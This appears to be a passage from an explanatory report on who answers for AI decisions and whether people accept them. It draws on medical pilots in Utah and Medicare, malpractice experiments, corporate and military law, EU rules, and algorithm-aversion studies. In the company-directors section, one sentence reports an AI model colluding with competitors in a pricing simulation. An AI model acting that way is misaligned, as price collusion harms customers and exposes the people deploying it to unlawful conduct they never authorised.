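The prescription may carry the name of a physician who never saw the case. Another physician reviews the renewal after the system sends it and might be liable for failing to ask about the test result, but would be working mainly from what the system had gathered.

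The pharmacist sees a label saying that an AI system issued the renewal, and can refer the prescription to a Doctronic physician. A pharmacist who filled a prescription for ten times the normal dose could be liable. But this dose is normal, and pharmacists often cannot see kidney test results.

The state approved the pilot and can cancel it, but the patient would probably get no money from the state, because governments are usually immune from lawsuits over licensing decisions. The agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires Doctronic to cover any claims against the two state offices if those claims arise from Doctronic's work.

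The doctor who ordered the blood test and never told her the result may be the person most at fault, even though that doctor was not part of the pilot.

### What Utah waived

Utah waived some professional discipline but left the patient's right to sue in place. Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* prohibits practicing a licensed profession without a license. The state agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic when its system renews prescriptions within the terms of the pilot. It also agreed not to discipline a provider merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the provider does not deal directly with the patient or another healthcare provider. This protection may not cover a physician who reviews a renewal carelessly, because reviewing involves more than being the named prescriber.

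The agreement preserves every legal remedy available to someone harmed by the system. National Law Review describes such agreements as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability". Utah also cannot waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene.

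Relaxing one of the rules could make a lawsuit harder. Utah normally requires telehealth providers to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, but the agreement exempts Doctronic's system. Doctronic promised to log every decision, so a lawyer could demand the log, though perhaps only after filing suit. Utah could fix this by giving patients the log of their own case on request.

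In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), Public Citizen complains that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. The complaint is too strong for this pilot, because Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not shield the company from lawsuits. But Doctronic's system has no medical license to revoke. The nearest equivalent is the state's power to end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

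### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

The prospect of a lawsuit can change how doctors use AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged two invented malpractice cases. The radiologist had missed lung cancer in one case and bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in the other. Participants were harsher on the radiologist if an AI system had found the abnormality. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, said that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI.

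A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 participants an invented case in which an AI system correctly flagged bleeding on a brain scan but the radiologist saw none. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, first without the AI's result and then with it. If the two groups were the same size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

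Participants in these experiments judged written summaries, without hearing from lawyers or deliberating as a jury. Still, most malpractice claims settle before trial, and both sides base a settlement partly on what they think a jury would do.

The results give radiologists a reason to defer to AI. Suppose the AI flags a spot that a radiologist thinks is 95% likely to be harmless. Ordering another scan has little downside for her, but dismissing the flag leaves a 5% chance that she misses a disease and faces a lawsuit that the flag would make harder to win. If she orders the scan in every such case, 19 patients will have an unnecessary scan for each one who needs it. That may be worthwhile for a possible brain bleed, but not for many harmless-looking spots elsewhere. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) quotes a researcher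 who is concerned that patients bear the cost, anxiety and discomfort of extra tests.

The second experiment also gives hospitals a reason to pay for two readings. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that this would take longer but reduce liability. In the heart-sound experiment, however, doctors who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were no better at catching its errors. A hospital could therefore pay for a second reading that protects it in court without making patients safer. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong is probably a better remedy. According to Penn State, this also reduced perceived liability, and it doesn't require radiologists to change how they work.

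### Medical law and California's two vetoes

In a malpractice case, a patient must normally show that a clinician fell below the professional standard of care and that this caused the injury. This test works fairly well at A1 and A2, where a clinician makes the decision. At A3, the patient may have to rely more on product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful.

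American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Makers of drugs and medical devices can often defend themselves by showing that they warned the doctor, who was in a position to protect the patient. That defense makes little sense when no doctor takes part in the decision.

California has barred companies that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025).

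Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), the bill would have barred developers of clinical AI, and the hospitals that select or deploy it, from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the system. They could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault. National Nurses United (2026) supported the bill as a way to stop companies from scapegoating the health worker who used the tool.

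Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected to the part that protected workers from retaliation for overriding AI. He said this part would make the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards. The bill stated that the commissioner would not have to make a final ruling on whether a worker had met those standards, but a retaliation claim would be hard to judge without considering whether the override was reasonable. Newsom's veto message did not discuss the liability provision.

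On the same day, Newsom vetoed SB 903, a bill on AI in mental health care. It would have let AI score a screening questionnaire but required a licensed professional to decide what the score meant, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) lists the bill's final votes as 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly. Newsom considered its restrictions too broad.

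California's governor signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions reserved for licensed clinicians and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' judgment. But the state did not adopt the proposed protections for clinicians who use that judgment to disagree with AI. A company that can't blame its software can still try to blame the clinician, which is how a moral crumple zone forms.

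### Company directors

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires directors to be natural persons and puts the board in charge of the company. Directors can delegate a great deal of work, but not their judgment on decisions the law reserves for them, such as approving a merger.

Courts rarely hold directors liable for decisions that turn out badly. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Without that protection, directors might refuse risky investments, including good ones.

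The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found that directors had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute oral presentation. Directors who bought a supermarket chain after reading a one-page AI summary could face a similar claim. However, Delaware now lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith.

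Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert, if they chose the expert with reasonable care and the matter is within the expert's competence. The law refers to a "person", so an AI system may not qualify, but a human analyst who used AI and vouched for the result probably would. Directors who want this protection should therefore ask a human expert to check the AI's forecast and vouch for it.

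Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that courts should keep deferring to directors under the business judgment rule only where AI informs their judgment without replacing it. Otherwise, the rule could protect directors who have given up their role. They also warn that documentation can replace judgment. For example, a board could keep perfect records of an AI recommendation that nobody had questioned.

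Directors have a separate duty of oversight, which matters more for operating decisions that software makes alone. They must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main legal and safety risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The plaintiff alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A board can delegate pricing to AI, but it must still make sure that someone monitors the AI. Claude Opus 4.6 colluded with competitors in a simulation, and a board that never asked whether its pricing AI was colluding too could face the same kind of claim.

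### Commanders and states

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders can be criminally liable for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

The doctrine fits autonomous weapons poorly because it assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, and software cannot have criminal intent. A commander who knowingly used a weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians could be directly guilty. But if the weapon had passed good tests and then killed civilians because of an unforeseen fault, perhaps nobody would have committed a crime, which is the gap Sparrow described.

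A state can still pay when no individual is guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed, without admitting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the warship *Vincennes* shot down their airliner. The families had waited almost eight years, and the payment did not establish who was to blame. An army that delegated more to machines could promise prompt compensation and name the commander who set each weapon's targets, area and time limit.

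### European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override an output and stop the system. In most cases the Act does not require a person to approve each decision, so it can be enough for someone to monitor the system and intervene when needed. Organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

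These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The Act does not cover military systems, and Montagnani and Passador note that it does not directly regulate company boards.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization can make such decisions only in certain circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. The person can generally ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

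In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore cannot safely avoid the EU's rule on automated decisions by having an employee sign off on whatever the score implies.

New product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. They apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

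These rules would help the patient who took metformin, but not a company that lost money on an AI's advice, because they don't cover purely financial losses. Manufacturers can also generally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Matthias's gap could therefore remain for unforeseeable harm, even under strict liability.

### Three remedies

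One remedy is strict liability for the deployer, which would make a clinic pay for harm its AI causes even if the clinic was careful. Suppose its software handles 100,000 renewals a year and causes ten serious injuries, each costing the patient $300,000. If patients had to prove carelessness, perhaps only two of the ten would win, and the clinic would pay $600,000. Under strict liability it would pay $3 million, or $30 per renewal.

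The higher cost would encourage prevention. Suppose checking patients' kidney tests would cost $1 million a year and prevent six of the ten injuries. Under the ordinary rule, the check would save the clinic only $360,000 in compensation, so the clinic would lose money by adding it. Under strict liability, the check would save $1.8 million, more than it costs.

But strict liability for AI alone could push clinics back to using doctors even where software is safer. If doctors caused 15 injuries in the same 100,000 renewals and patients still had to prove carelessness, the clinic would pay for three of those injuries, or $900,000. Doctors would then look cheaper than software even though they injured more people. To avoid this, clinics should face the same liability rule whether a doctor or a machine makes the decision.

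Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers are best placed to fix a fault for every customer at once, but deployers are easier for a patient to identify, and they choose which patients the system treats. The patient should be able to claim from the deployer, which could then recover money from the developer if the model was at fault. A small clinic may lack the bargaining power to get this right of recovery into a contract, so a law may have to provide it.

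Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money to pay injured patients, much as car insurance does for people hurt in crashes. Matthias mentions insurance as a way for society to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Insurers could also charge more for riskier systems. Their main difficulty is that one fault can injure many people at once. If an update harmed 1,000 patients and each lost $300,000, the total would be $300 million, far more than most clinics' policies would cover.

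The third remedy is to name a person who must explain the system's errors and has the power to stop it. British regulators have done something similar in banking since 2016 by making named senior managers answerable for particular parts of a bank. The regulators can punish a manager for a failure in their area if the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

| | Strict liability for the deployer | Compulsory insurance | Named responsible person |
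|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Yes, if the deployer can afford it | Yes, up to the policy's limit | No |
| Explanation | Perhaps, through a lawsuit | Seldom | Yes |
| Incentive to prevent harm | Strong | Depends on whether premiums reflect risk | Depends on the person's power to act |
| Main danger | Discourages AI that is safer than people | One fault causes more claims than the policy covers | The person becomes a moral crumple zone |

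In medicine, strict liability, insurance and a named responsible person work best together. Strict liability determines who pays, insurance ensures they can, and the named person explains what went wrong and puts it right. That person needs access to the logs, enough staff to investigate complaints, and authority to halt the system without the sales department's approval.

Strict liability would not suit business policy. Directors who had to pay for every failed acquisition would soon stop making any, and this is one reason for the business judgment rule.

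### Whether someone must decide each case

Accountability often does not require a human to decide each case. A clinic can compensate a patient whether or not a doctor approved her prescription. A medical director with good logs can probably explain an error better than a doctor who approved the prescription in 72 seconds and no longer remembers it.

A person who decides a case with enough time and information can fairly be blamed for deciding it badly. However, requiring a reviewer to sign off on an AI decision does not give them that time or information. If the reviewer had no realistic chance of noticing the error, the signature only determines who gets blamed.

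Making someone further up the organization answerable would not satisfy people who want a person to judge each case before anyone is killed or imprisoned. Their objection is a reason to insist that a person decides each case, and also to protect that person's time and independence.

Utah could test whether accountability works without a physician approving each case. Doctronic's agreement already requires a final report on incidents of harm and any legal action. The state could add a drill in which officials plant 50 errors in test records, half with a physician's prior approval and half without. Investigators would then use the logs to determine what went wrong, who must explain it, who can fix it and whose insurance would pay. If they did as well without the physician's approval, accountability would be a weak reason to require it for every prescription renewal. If they could not trace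 the errors in either group, the pilot should not expand until they could.

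## Whether people accept decisions made by AI

An AI system will do little good if patients refuse it or doctors ignore it, even if it is accurate and someone answers for its mistakes. Some experiments find that people avoid algorithms, while others find that people prefer them. Much of this difference depends on whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes and whether it was advising them or deciding for them.

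### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output, or using it less, even when the machine is known to be more accurate. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with about 2,400 people. In the first, participants played admissions officers at a business school and predicted how well real past applicants had done there. Some participants first saw how both they and a statistical model performed on 15 applicants, while others saw only their own performance, only the model's, or neither. They all then chose whether to stake a cash bonus on their own predictions or on the model's.

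People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though participants' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the admissions task and nearly twice as large on a second task about airline traffic. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's results and a person's saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the person in only one.

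Patients usually learn about medical errors one at a time, from the news or from friends. If a clinic publicized each of its AI system's mistakes but not its doctors', patients could come to distrust the system even if it made fewer mistakes than the doctors did.

Giving people a little control over a model's predictions can restore their willingness to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a mathematics test, after telling them that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its predictions. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the predictions.

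In a larger experiment, the amount of control hardly affected how many participants chose to use the model. The share who chose it was 71% when they could adjust its predictions by 10 percentiles, 71% when they could adjust them by 5 and 68% when they could adjust them by 2, compared with 47% when they could not adjust them. Participants who could adjust the predictions were also more accurate, mainly because more of them used the model.

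An adjustment of 2 percentiles does almost nothing to correct errors that average 17.5. Allowing the adjustment helped in these experiments because the model was more accurate than the participants. The same token control would have led people to rely on a bad model. A hospital should therefore establish that a system is safe before looking for ways to make people comfortable with it.

### When people prefer algorithms

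Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found by contrast that people who had not seen an algorithm fail preferred its advice to advice from other people. They had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them revise their guesses. Participants moved 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. Participants also relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm when predicting which songs would be popular and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to favor human advice.

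The findings of Dietvorst and colleagues are compatible with those of Logg and colleagues. In Dietvorst's experiments, participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were about evenly split. Logg and colleagues also found that people's confidence in their own judgment affects whether they choose an algorithm. When a bonus was at stake, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another person's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

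Professionals were harder to persuade. Seventy people who worked in US national security gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. With the algorithm's advice, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants, though this is weak evidence because the comparison covered only three forecasts. Since their reluctance was not specific to machines, explaining the algorithm better would not necessarily overcome it.

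Guessing someone's weight is also not a high-stakes decision. These participants could ignore the advice without consequence, so the experiments are evidence about A1 but not about letting a machine decide.

### Patients who feel their case is unique

In medicine, people tend to prefer a human provider to an equally good AI. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, attribute much of this to "uniqueness neglect", the concern that a machine will overlook a patient's particular characteristics. Resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unusual. It disappeared when the care was described as personalized or was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

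Researchers came to disagree about how strong the preference is. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three of the studies, in which people rated their preference between two providers on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning indifference. In all six comparisons where the AI was more accurate than the human, the average rating was between 4.6 and 6.0, so participants preferred the AI, but less strongly than they would have preferred a human with the same advantage in accuracy.

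Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They argued that patients weigh their dislike of it against accuracy and price. In one study, people chose among providers that were 81% to 87% accurate and cost $20 to $60. Whether the provider was human mattered slightly more than accuracy, and both mattered far more than price. Accuracy might well have mattered most if it had varied by more than 6 points.

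### Decisions about life and death

People object more firmly when a machine makes a moral decision. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked separate groups to rate, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for a person or a machine to make the same decision.

| Decision | Made by a person | Made by a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
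| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

A good outcome made the machine's decision more acceptable, but still less acceptable than a person's. Participants rated machines as much less able to think than people and almost unable to feel, and these ratings statistically explained much of their objection. But giving the machine an expressive voice and a claim to have emotions did not make its decisions significantly more acceptable.

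When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the surgery, 4 chose the machine, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with advice from the machine. In another study, participants had to choose between the doctor and the machine. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% chose the machine, but 72% did when the machine succeeded 95% of the time.

The second result depended on participants seeing the two success rates side by side. When separate groups each rated a single decision-maker, they found a machine with a 95% success rate no more acceptable than one with a 75% rate, even though they read that doctors averaged 75%. In the direct comparison, the remaining 28% still chose a doctor who would fail five times as often as the machine. Some may have doubted the numbers, but others probably objected to a machine making the decision, however accurate it was.

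### What the reviews found

Two reviews from 2025 combine much of this research. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analyzed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations). If one person rated an AI and another rated a human alternative, the AI would get the higher rating about 44% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that resistance depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and is often an artifact of how researchers study it.

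The other review covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, co-author Jackson Lu explains that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and that the task needs no personal treatment. For most people, forecasting sales meets both conditions, while medical care often fails the second. Because the review compared different tasks, it cannot show by itself that changing people's view of an AI's ability would change their preference. Bigman and Gray's direct comparison suggests that it can. The objection to letting a machine kill does not clearly fall under either condition.

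The claim that about 75% of studies find aversion has no clear source, and such a count would be hard to interpret anyway because it depends on whether only statistically significant results are included. Suppose the true effect were a modest 0.21 in every study and each study compared two groups of 100 people. About 93% of studies would find some preference for humans, but only about 32% would find a statistically significant one.

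Averages also hide disagreement between people. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in various settings were about equally divided. Many became more favorable to the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not change their preference.

### What surveys ask

Surveys often don't distinguish between AI helping with a decision and AI making it. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 US adults how they would feel if their own health care provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable and 39% comfortable. Respondents may have taken "relied on" to mean reading the AI's suggestions or following them blindly. In the same survey, 65% wanted AI used in their own skin cancer screening, but only 31% wanted it to help determine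 their pain medication after surgery.

Those answers date from just after ChatGPT's release, so they are a poor guide to opinion in late 2026. In a Pew survey from June 2025, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but 73% would let it help them at least a little with everyday tasks.

Doctors are more strongly opposed to letting AI make decisions on its own. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a 2026 survey by Sermo, a company that runs an online network for doctors and sells market research. Ninety-nine percent of respondents said physicians should retain final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none said AI should manage routine clinical decisions without physician oversight. EMARKETER doesn't report how many doctors were surveyed or the exact questions. It is surprising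 that no respondent supported unsupervised AI for routine decisions, since a few prominent physicians publicly do.

But doctors' behavior is consistent with their answers. In the American Medical Association's March survey, 39% of doctors who use AI used it to summarize research or standards of care, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Doctors' views deserve weight because they know the work, but they also have authority and income to lose. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to bet on the model when it would replace someone else's forecasts than when it would replace their own.

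Executives report much more enthusiasm for AI's advice than for its decisions, even in a survey by SAP, which sells business software with AI in it. Bana and Julka cite the survey's finding that about 74% of executives had more confidence in AI's business advice than in advice from colleagues or friends. SAP, which published the survey in 2025, also reported that 38% would trust AI to make business decisions on their behalf.

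### Medicare's AI review of treatment requests

Since January 2026, some older Americans have had no choice about whether AI is used in decisions about their care. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, is testing AI review of treatment requests in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, WISeR, will run until the end of 2031 and covers more than a dozen services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain and some knee surgery.

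Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes the process:

1. The doctor uploads the reasons for the treatment to an online portal.
2. AI supplied by a technology company assesses whether Medicare should cover it.
3. If the AI would refuse, a human clinician at the company must review the case.
4. The doctor should receive an answer within 72 hours.

A person therefore formally issues every refusal. On the five-level scale, refusals are at A2, while approvals could be at A3 if nobody checks them. According to Particle.news' *Medicare to Test AI-Screened Prior Authorization in Six States Starting in 2026*, the pilot excludes emergency care, and the companies' pay depends on savings. The clinician who reviews a refusal thus works for a business that may gain from it.

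Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, has a spinal condition that makes standing painful. Medicare refused three times to approve an injection that was part of his planned treatment, although his doctors sent more documents. After the third refusal, he learned that AI was involved. "I was outraged," he told Knowles, and asked whether there wasn't even a person at the other end. The rules required a human reviewer, but a reviewer does little to reassure a patient who never hears from them.

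Doctors complain mostly about delay. Jeb Shepard of the Washington State Medical Association told Knowles that some patients had waited four weeks or more. A report from Sen. Maria Cantwell's office, using data from 16 Washington hospitals, found that patients were waiting two to four times longer for the procedures. The report also found that the pilot had delayed steroid injections for nearly 100 patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*. An Oklahoma patient told KFF Health News that he had skipped an extra appointment because its only purpose was to fill out a form about how he felt.

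The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the pilot and released about 1,000 pages. The group says the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients. Abe Sutton, who directs the Medicare agency's innovation center, said in April that the agency was monitoring the pilot closely and "will take corrective action" if it creates inappropriate barriers to care, The Arizona Republic reported.

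These reports are good evidence that patients have waited longer, but weak evidence that the AI judges requests badly. Traditional Medicare seldom required advance approval before the pilot, so doctors reviewing the same requests without AI would also have added paperwork and delay. Some of the refused treatments may also have been unnecessary, which is what the pilot is meant to detect. To separate these causes, the agency could randomly assign requests to review with or without AI under the same rules, and have independent doctors judge a sample from each group.

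Magnuson's anger may also have had more to do with the refusal than with the machine. In experiments published in 2022, Gizem Yalcin and colleagues found that people were less pleased by a favorable decision from an algorithm than by one from a person, but that who or what decided made less difference when the decision was unfavorable.

### Bias or reason

People disagree about whether such discomfort is a mistake to correct or a legitimate concern to respect. Dietvorst and colleagues treat avoiding a better algorithm as an error because it makes people less accurate, as it did in their experiments. Evidence also suggests that people apply a double standard. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge ran five experiments with 2,699 participants and found that people resist medical AI partly because it seems like a black box,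 and partly because they overestimate how well they understand the way human doctors decide.

Other discomfort does not rest on a factual mistake. A patient who fears that software will miss something unusual about her may be right if her record leaves out her falls or skipped pills. Someone else may think that only a being capable of compassion should decide whether a child has risky surgery. That is a claim about who is entitled to decide, so it is not refuted by showing that AI has better success rates.

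One practical test is to give people accurate information about both options and see who changes their mind. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that many would, since far more participants chose the machine in the group told that it was more accurate than the doctor. If someone still objects after understanding the figures, it is hard to call the objection a bias merely because it leads to worse results on average. The same principle already applies to medical treatment, since a competent adult may refuse even a lifesaving operation for reasons the doctor thinks foolish.

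The right to refuse protects patients from having something done to them, but it does not automatically entitle them to the alternative they prefer. A patient who sees a doctor for a routine renewal because they are uncomfortable with AI may take an appointment that a sicker patient needs. Hospitals also don't honor every preference about who provides care. Few people would defend a patient's demand for a doctor of a particular race, even if the discomfort behind it were sincere.

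Individual consent also cannot settle decisions that affect many people at once. No one can ask each pilot for permission before an air defense system acts, and workers cannot individually opt out of a factory closure. People have to raise their discomfort with such decisions through public debate, law or negotiation, where they can weigh it against lives or jobs. For an individual patient, it is usually fairest to offer a human alternative with a reasonable wait and to tell the patient which option is safer.

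### When discomfort cancels out accuracy

People's comfort with algorithms already affects how companies present their products. Logg and colleagues give the example of Stitch Fix, a clothing company that combines algorithms with human stylists but includes a personal note from a stylist in each shipment. EMARKETER considers health care organizations unlikely to adopt AI-driven care without a person in the loop, because of doctors' attitudes and unresolved questions about malpractice.

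Discomfort with AI can also make a more accurate system do more harm than the people it replaces. Suppose 1,000 patients at a clinic need repeat prescriptions. Doctors make a harmful mistake in 4% of cases and software in 2%, so the doctors would harm 40 patients and the software 20. Now suppose the clinic makes everyone use the software, and 100 patients stop taking their medicine to avoid it. If 30 of them come to harm, along with 18 of the 900 who use the software, the total is 48, which is more than the doctors would have harmed. If the clinic instead lets patients choose, and 300 choose a doctor and 700 the software, the total is 26.

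With these figures, the software loses its advantage once about 7% of patients give up treatment. Safety alone can therefore justify letting people choose, even to someone who thinks their discomfort is irrational.

### What makes people more comfortable

A record of results helps most when people can compare it with the alternative. A clinic might persuade nobody by advertising only its software's 95% success rate, but persuade most patients by including the doctors' rate. Participants in the admissions experiment also saw a comparison, but it did not help. They saw individual predictions turn out wrong, whereas Bigman and Gray's participants read a single summary figure showing a much larger gap in performance. A clinic should still disclose its software's serious errors, and report the doctors' errors in the same way.

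Access to a person also helps. In the studies by Longoni and colleagues, resistance disappeared when a human provider made the decision with AI's support. That is evidence for A1 or A2, but it does not show that the chance to appeal afterward reassures people as much. The Medicare pilot suggests that, to be as reassuring, an appeal would need a reviewer who does not profit from refusals, explains the decision to the patient, and answers before the delay does harm.

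Having a choice may partly explain the contrast between Medicare's pilot and Utah's. Patients in Utah choose to renew a prescription through Doctronic and can see a doctor instead, while patients in the Medicare pilot did not sign up for it. The comparison is imperfect because Utah's system renews drugs people already take, while Medicare's may withhold a treatment they want. People who choose Doctronic are also likely to be more comfortable with AI than most, so their satisfaction would not show how others would react if the service became compulsory.

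Most of the evidence comes from people imagining a decision or betting a few dollars, so a clinic could learn more by recording what patients do. It could offer patients with routine prescription renewals a choice between AI software and a doctor, and randomly vary what they see first: no error rates, the error rates of both, or those rates plus a promise that a doctor will reconsider any decision within a day. The clinic should also track who comes back after the software makes a mistake, and who stops taking their medicine. If most patients chose the software once they saw the error rates and stayed with it after a mistake, discomfort would be a small obstacle to delegating renewals. If a large group kept choosing the doctor whatever they saw, the clinic would need to keep enough doctors to serve them.
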